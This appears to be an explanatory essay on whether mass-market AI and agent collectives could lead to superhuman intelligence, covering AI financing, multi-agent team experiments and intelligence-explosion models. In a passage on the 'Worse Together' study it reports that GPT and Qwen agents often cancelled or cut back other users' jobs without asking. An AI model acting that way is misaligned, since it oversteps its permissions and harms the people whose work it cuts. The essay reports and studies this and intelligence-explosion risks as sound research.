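Distillation by itself brings a follower up to the leader's level and not much further. It can still affect the best systems, because laboratories restrict them to prevent it. OpenAI, for example, doesn't show users its reasoning models' full chains of thought, partly to keep competitors from training on them. Identity checks and account closures also make distillation harder. A laboratory that wants to protect its reward for building the next model therefore has a reason to limit what the public can do with the current one.

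### Building on credit

Because so much of the construction is financed on the expectation of future sales, weak sales could lead companies to build less. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

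Financing is circular when a supplier invests in its own customer. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia $30 billion, while OpenAI was buying Amazon's cloud services and Nvidia's chips. Dubach points out that such deals are normal for infrastructure suppliers, but they make it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. If OpenAI's customers spent less than it expected, its suppliers would lose sales and the value of their investment.

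Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. By November it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The amount due by 2030 averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with annualized sales of $81 billion. Anthropic can't simply cancel if sales fall short, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which covered an earlier total of $518 billion.

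According to S&P Global (2026), companies in such a boom usually keep investing until the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, and then investment falls for some time. Progress would continue during a fall, since the installed chips would keep working and researchers would find better ways to use them. But a laboratory that planned its next model around a data centre ten times larger might have to wait years.

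### Progress without a mass market

GPT-4 is the best evidence of what a laboratory can do before it has a mass market. It finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, which puts the date in early August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. Neither ChatGPT's revenue nor its users' conversations contributed to that training run. ChatGPT did help a little afterwards, as OpenAI said it used lessons from it to adjust GPT-4's behaviour before release. Microsoft had paid for much of the work, starting with a $1 billion investment in 2019. Google supported DeepMind while it built AlphaZero, a program with no customers. Both companies had grown rich from mass markets for other products.

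A laboratory can also build its best model without selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which it decided against releasing in April 2026. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Mythos finished training in mid-February, about 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. This is weaker evidence than GPT-4, because by then Anthropic had billions of dollars from customers of its earlier models, and its investors expected many billions more.

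A rich sponsor could afford early progress in AI but could not afford current progress. The Planetary Society estimates that the American government spent about $257 billion in 2020 dollars on the Apollo programme over 14 years. The five cloud companies are spending roughly three times that in 2026 alone. If a laboratory had a fixed yearly budget and chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, it would wait almost nine years for ten times as much computing power. The computation used for training has recently grown fivefold each year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Better algorithms would shorten the longer wait, but progress would still slow considerably.

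The spread of AI therefore does cause progress at the frontier, mostly through money and mostly since 2023. But that money comes mainly from customers who pay a lot. If a government banned free chatbots but let businesses keep buying the best models, it would probably delay superhuman intelligence only slightly. A ban on all sales would remove investors' reason to fund the work. Sales could matter less if a laboratory gained more from using its own AI than from selling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

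## Could many cheap systems together exceed human intelligence?

Superhuman intelligence might come from many modest machines working together. If so, the spread of AI could produce it directly, without any single system becoming much better than the ones people already have.

### Networks, collectives and services

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". He also said that the internet was progressing faster than other ways of combining people and machines, and that it might lead to the Singularity first.

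"Wake up" sounds like becoming conscious, but a network could solve problems better than any person without being conscious. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based only on behaviour. A group counts as one agent if treating it as a single rational decision-maker with a goal accurately predicts what it does. One example is a learning program with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions the "critic" rates highly, and a critic that only tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the real reward, but together they behave as if they were pursuing it. Jørgensen and his co-authors worry that simple AI systems could accidentally combine in a similar way into a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has alone.

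In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer. Cheap AI is most relevant to the collective form. Bostrom thought collectives do best on problems whose parts they can solve and check separately.

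A crowd can play chess far better than its average member and still lose to one stronger player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after several strong young players had made suggestions. Kasparov won, but he said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, than from a single all-purpose agent. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services as people need them. Companies have since built single language models that can do many of these tasks. But they also build products that pass work between several models and tools, which is closer to what Drexler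 described.

### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind update Drexler's idea. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example of a financial report, a coordinating agent asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. Together, they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

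For this to work on a large scale, the agents need complementary skills, which they may get from different tools or from software built for a particular field. They also need shared protocols, so that one agent can find another and give it work. Two such standards already exist. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate. Transaction costs also have to be low, because if connecting agents takes too much effort, the network stays sparse and general ability emerges later, if at all.

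Tomašev and colleagues think economics favours a patchwork of systems, because the best model costs too much for most tasks and businesses will choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They warn that nobody may notice when a patchwork AGI arrives, and suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, in a wide enough range of fields.

Complementary skills are the most doubtful of these conditions. The agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools, and a single current agent can search, read filings and run code. Language models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others, so a specialist model often adds less than a human specialist. Cost is a better argument for combining systems, since a business can save money by giving the easy parts of a job to a cheap model even when an expensive one could do everything.

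In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the vision of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though a scribe who kept the accounts didn't understand what the system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and even more AI agents, which could copy themselves, divide up a problem and recombine the results.

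They also cite their own research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. These models often write out something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view, and strengthening this behavior made them more accurate. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but the debate happens inside one model, so it doesn't show that anyone needs many separate systems. The historical comparison has a similar weakness. People had to form societies to think on a larger scale because nobody can enlarge or copy a brain, but engineers can do both with a model.

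In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat collectives of AI systems as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Their definition is demanding: a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence.

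AI collectives would have some advantages over human organisations. Copies of one model could share the same goals, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, removing the need for many layers of management. Copies could also share what they learn by combining the changes to their parameters. But Genewein and colleagues say that the gains of today's AI groups often come from working in parallel rather than specialising. They leave open how much a group of identical models can achieve beyond that. The route they describe also starts with systems already at human level, so it doesn't suggest that a billion weaker ones would be enough.

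### A vote among 101 judges

Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(101, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. This comes to about 98 per cent. On average 60.6 judges are right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number falls roughly two standard deviations short. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. It also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

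If all 101 judges make the same errors, however, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single judge.

Copies of one model fall somewhere between these cases. Their answers can differ, because the software usually chooses words with some randomness, but the copies had the same training, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. A model might be right 90 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half, for an average of 60 per cent. A majority vote of 101 copies would almost always be right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, which would lower the average to about 50 per cent. Using ten thousand copies wouldn't help. Models from different companies make less similar mistakes, but the companies train them on much of the same text.

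A group can do much better if somebody can check its answers, because then a single correct one is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but reaching that figure takes a million attempts if the chance is one in a million. Many cheap systems can therefore make up for a lack of ability, but only if each has some chance of finding the answer and all the attempts together cost no more than a better model.

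### Teams and single agents at equal cost

Five agents that discuss a question use at least five times as much computation as one agent that answers it once. If they do better, the reason may be the discussion or the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to separate the two. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. But a vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The debate used more computation than the vote and was about three percentage points less accurate. Across the studies, teams did 4.2 points worse on average than a single model that could answer several times or had a similar budget.

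Agents can talk one another out of correct answers as well as into them. In a simple model that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses, each round of discussion corrects a fraction a of the wrong agents and misleads a fraction b of the right ones. Accuracy then moves toward

a / (a + b).

If discussion corrects 20 per cent of the wrong agents and misleads 10 per cent of the right ones, accuracy moves toward 67 per cent. A group that starts at 50 per cent improves, but one that starts at 80 per cent gets worse.

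Messages between agents also lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that a summary of what an agent has read can't contain more information about the answer than the original material. An ideal single agent with all the material should therefore do at least as well as a team that passes summaries. They tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and the best kind of team 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the difference almost disappeared. A team did better when the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the context with random words, probably because working in separate steps helped it filter them out.

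The largest controlled experiment tested multi-step work with software tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To equalise computation, the experiment gave a single agent more rounds of reasoning than each team member. The table shows average success rates.

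| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on the business. This supports the example that Tomašev and colleagues chose, although the gain came from dividing the work rather than from combining different models. In *Minecraft*, a building game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory,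 which wasted effort on tasks that hardly needed doing.

The average effect across all tasks and teams was close to zero, at −0.3 per cent. That average depends on the choice of tasks, so the spread is more informative. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this holds for newer models, teamwork will add less to any given task as the models improve, though people will also give them harder tasks. The rule is rough, because their full formula explained less than two fifths of the variation in performance, and one kind of team improved on the office tasks even though a single agent already succeeded at 63 per cent of them. The experiment also used models from 2025 and teams of no more than four agents.

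Training may help agents cooperate better. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in teams of four and rewarded the whole team whenever any member succeeded. In one task, each agent searched its own copy of a branching maze for the exit. Agents that could exchange messages repeated nearly 50 per cent less work and beat the same number of agents searching alone by up to 9.4 percentage points. Both groups had the same computing budgets, so the gain came from cooperation. But the models and the maze were very simple, and nobody has shown a gain of this size for teams of the best models on real work.

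Jha and colleagues also explain why cooperation gets harder in larger groups. Suppose one agent has to collect a fact from each of the N − 1 others, and each transfer succeeds with probability q. All the facts arrive with probability q^(N−1). If q is 95 per cent, the chance of getting every fact is 86 per cent for a team of four, 46 per cent for sixteen and 4 per cent for sixty-four. Agents can reduce the losses by checking and asking again, but that takes more messages.

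Many of the failures researchers observe in teams of AI agents resemble those in human teams. In the three-agent teams of *Sanzaru* (2026), agents told a fact to the teammate who didn't need it, asked again when they already had the right instruction, or acted before anyone had an answer. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the agent in charge sometimes submitted the work before a colleague had replied, more often in larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents to a web-development team made it more efficient at first, until the burden of coordination outweighed the benefit. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, in which he warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

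### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Comparisons at equal cost leave out time, and saving time can be the best reason to use a team. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The work took 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century.

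This is the best example so far of a large AI collective achieving something that people had not. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". We therefore can't tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the better model. The group wasn't cheap either, since OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is at least $100 per agent.

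Mathematics also suits such an effort unusually well because agents can check proofs far more reliably than ideas for a company's strategy or a medical treatment.

### Could agents on personal devices combine?

An agent can send another agent a thousand tokens of text, or about 4,000 characters, over a home connection in a few thousandths of a second. Volunteers have shared computing power over such connections for decades. Folding@home, for example, has used people's home computers to simulate proteins since 2000. This works because each computer can do its part without waiting for the others.

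Sharing what the agents learn is much slower. The changes to a model with 4 billion parameters take up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them would take about 53 minutes on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, but less than a fifth of a second on a 400-gigabit link in a data centre. Researchers can compress the changes and send them less often, but agents in a data centre keep a large advantage. They can also use models far too big for a phone, and the world's data-centre capacity to run those models is growing several-fold a year.

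Sharing information would also be difficult in very large groups. If a million phones each sent a 100-token message to all the others, every phone would receive 100 million tokens, far more than its model could read at once. The group would need intermediaries to summarise the messages and pass them on, and each summary could leave out something important.

A small model can also do much better by consulting a single stronger one. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, that learned when to consult OpenAI's much stronger o3. When encouraged to consult o3, it did better than o3 alone on three of four datasets. A phone or home computer could work this way today, but would depend on a data centre for the hard parts.

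The most serious obstacle is that agents on personal devices belong to different people, who want different things. This would remain a problem even if every agent ran in the same data centre. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when users with separate agents have to share something. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had overnight jobs to run, but their shared budget was too small to run every job. One Claude Opus 5 agent serving everybody achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

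Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the proportion of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents acted more readily, but they often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents often failed to book an urgent patient even when one of them had all the necessary facts, so better communication alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

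Paliskara and colleagues found ways to close the gap. Teams of four and eight got better results than a single agent serving everybody when they were given a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to put the most valuable work first. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's original 84.3 per cent. But all these agents had to follow the same instructions or the same leader. A billion privately owned agents could work together this way only if their owners agreed on common rules and accepted that their own requests might sometimes come last.

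## Would human-level AI lead to superhuman AI?

Even if a billion cheap agents never combine into a superintelligence, a single laboratory might build one by using its AI to design better AI. This idea is older than the personal computer, but for most of its history people could only argue about it in the abstract. Since 2025, laboratories have published enough about their own use of AI for economists to start analyzing the idea quantitatively.

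### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, sketched the idea in an essay three years before his well-known paper. Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If so, they could probably match a baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

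*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that machines would design all the later ones. He called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. People often leave out that condition, but a version of Vinge's essay titled *Technological Singularity* includes it when quoting the passage.

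Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far better than everyone at everything, so it can't show that a human-level machine would lead to such a machine.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued as follows.

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
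3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence.

He defined superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Every premise was also conditional on no war, ban or loss of interest stopping the work.

Chalmers offered two arguments for the premise that human-level AI will arrive. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to produce it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that an imitation wouldn't really understand anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone.

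Whether AI can go from human level to slightly above it depends on how engineers reach human level. Chalmers thought they would probably use an "extendible" method, one that is easy to improve. Having children isn't extendible, because it produces human-level intelligence but parents can't adjust the process to produce a genius. Copying a brain isn't either, because a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning procedure and run it for longer.

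This premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. Developers build language models by machine learning and extend the method with every release. Rejecting the premise means claiming that the method will stop working at about the human level, which would be quite a coincidence. The best reason to expect it to stop there is that the models learn from text that people wrote. But reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't have this limit, and AI already plays chess better than any person. The limit could still exist for work that nobody knows how to grade.

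Getting from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence takes a chain of machines, each of which designs a significantly better successor. This requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He considered this assumption the most promising one for critics to attack. If a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point.

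Chalmers also restated the argument without assuming that intelligence is one measurable thing, which answers much of Kevin Kelly's objection that it has no single scale. The argument requires only one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at programming AI, and other abilities that improve along with it. A machine could start the process while below human level at most things, as long as it was good enough at AI research. An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily improve every ability, though. Chalmers found it more plausible that it would increase scientific ability than the capacity for happiness.

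### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that Chalmers and others have given far too little support for the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad's historical evidence comes from hardware. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. But computers haven't become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites the finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential growth in computing power brings only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

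Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, however. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the Elo rating used in chess is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points. That multiplies the odds by

10^(242/400) ≈ 4.

On this scale, the strength of chess programs grows exponentially as computing power does, but at a slower rate. Nobody knows which scale corresponds to a machine's usefulness in AI research, so the chess data support Thorstad less than they seem to, though they do support the weaker claim that returns diminish.

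Thorstad also criticises Nick Bostrom, who wrote that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom considered a system whose intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant human effort. The same effort brings ever larger gains, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. Once the system supplies the effort itself, its rate of improvement grows with the square of its intelligence, and growth becomes explosive. According to another *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he rejects Bostrom's starting point because, if fifty years of better hardware brought diminishing gains in intelligence, recalcitrance has been rising.

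His remaining objections include the familiar ones that good ideas get harder to find and that one slow stage can hold up all the others. Both are probably true of AI research. But harder ideas don't necessarily slow progress, because a self-improving system also brings a growing workforce. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that AI could still improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

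### A race between researchers and difficulty

Economists have a standard way of comparing a growing workforce with ideas that are getting harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to a laboratory where AI does all the research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Let A be the quality of the laboratory's AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then

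dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ.

The number β says how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ says how much extra output comes from extra researchers working at the same time. With AI doing the research, better software means more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Everything then depends on the returns to research effort,

r = λ/β.

The case of λ = 1, in which twice as many researchers produce twice as much, shows why. Each time the software doubles in quality, the workforce doubles. Meanwhile, the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work. Dividing the work by the workforce shows that each doubling takes

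2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^−(1−1/r)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Work needed for the next doubling | Researchers | Time for the next doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | Twice as many | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 1 | Twice as much | Twice as many | The same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | Twice as many | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

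Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. At r = 2 they take just over three years, and the formula allows any number of doublings within three years and five months. At r = 0.5 they take about a thousand years, even though AI does all the work and never stops improving. So Thorstad could be right that each improvement is harder than the last but wrong that progress must slow down.

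Values of r close to 1 are harder to tell apart. Ten doublings take about 14.5 years at r = 0.9 and 7.7 years at r = 1.1. Growth slows in the first case and accelerates in the second, but an observer would need precise data over several doublings to know which was happening.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software in a field improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates by Ege Erdil, Tom Davidson, Anson Ho and their co-authors.

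| Field | Estimated by | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the estimate for language models lies wholly above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's results that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, if there were no other obstacles.

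That calculation uses λ = 1.40, an average across three fields, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so a value of 1.40 is odd. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The conclusion still holds, but the speed depends on λ as well as r.

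A bigger problem is that the laboratories' computing power grew enormously during the years these estimates cover. Some improvements credited to software may have worked only because the models were getting larger. The transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips than the historical data suggest. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by counting the people who had published in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrowed.

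Other omissions could make the true value higher. Most of the estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training, including reinforcement learning and better tools. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one brilliant one. But r can't stay above 1 forever, because software eventually runs into physical limits. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, since friction usually slows it into an S-curve long before it becomes vertical. They say nobody knows where that slowdown would begin for AI research.

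### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the most extreme case, in which ideas never get harder to find. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and that AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. After two years the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is

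2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so speed goes to infinity at the end of the fourth year. Unlike Kurzweil's smooth curve, this curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Ord proved in 2026 that a series of generations leads to a singularity exactly when the durations of all the generations add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to more than any limit. Solomonoff's series meets both conditions. If the generations instead take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total duration grows without end, and there is no singularity however large each improvement is. If the total duration is finite, even adding the same small amount in each generation is enough.

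The time between generations therefore matters more than the size of the steps. That time can't shrink to zero, because engineers have to make chips and train models, which can take three months or more for a leading model. Suppose three months is the shortest possible generation in Solomonoff's example. The first four generations take 3 years and 9 months, as before. From then on, speed doubles every three months, so it grows 16-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

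The equation with r treats improvement as continuous, so it doesn't account for the minimum time each generation of AI may need. At r = 2, the doublings get closer together and converge on a fixed date, as in Solomonoff's series. A minimum time per generation would prevent that.

Ord thinks the growth rate might climb while AI takes over the research, level off once generations are about as short as they can get, and decline as the software nears its limits. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

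### Can more researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a laboratory automates its research but has no more chips than before, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, written σ. When σ is above 1, extra thought can largely make up for missing experiments, for instance by choosing better ones to run. When σ is below 1, the available experiments set an upper limit on progress, however much thought is added.

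Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine computing power K and labour L in the formula

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where F is the effective amount of research and γ the weight of computing power. The table shows what happens to F if both inputs have equal weight and only labour grows.

| σ | Labour doubles | Labour grows a thousandfold |
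|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times the research | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 266 times |

The value of σ hardly matters while AI only doubles the labour, but with a thousandfold increase it makes the difference between twice as much research and 266 times as much. A laboratory could therefore benefit steadily from automation for years without learning whether it will reach a bottleneck.

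Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used more of it per employee, and the strength of that response gives σ. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggested that labour and computing power were good substitutes.

Their other version of the calculation assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. A laboratory then needs a certain number of large experiments rather than a certain amount of computing power. With the same data, this version gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

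So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This particularly undermines the −0.10 estimate, which controls for training computation. Under their assumption, holding training computation fixed also fixes research computation, so only the number of employees can vary with prices. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements.

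If experiments have to grow with the models, more efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck. A method that halves the cost of training lets a company train a model twice as large for the same money, and an experiment close to that size costs as much as before. Researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from experiments on small ones. They can already do this to some extent, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve it, though they call the evidence on the question mixed.

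### Efficiency and capability

The simple model represents software quality as a single number, so it treats a thousand copies of a weak AI as equal to some smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli argues that this is implausible because it would mean, for example, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

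Tadepalli's October 2026 paper replaces that number with two. **Capability** is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. **Efficiency** is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, but progress still depends on people finishing theirs. AI can take on more kinds of task if only capability improves, but the same computing power is spread across more of them.

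Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The central estimate for capability is 3.45. It relies on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

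Every input is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from one input, how fast efficiency is improving, for which published estimates differ tenfold.

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it overstates the chance of an explosion if σ is low. The capability estimate may also be too high, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and scorable results, whereas the hardest part of research is often deciding what to try.

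### Tests of AI doing AI research

AI's record on research tasks is mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could only complete tasks that took seconds. In one case, AI systems working alone found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. In some situations they also predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work, so they have some ability to choose what to try.

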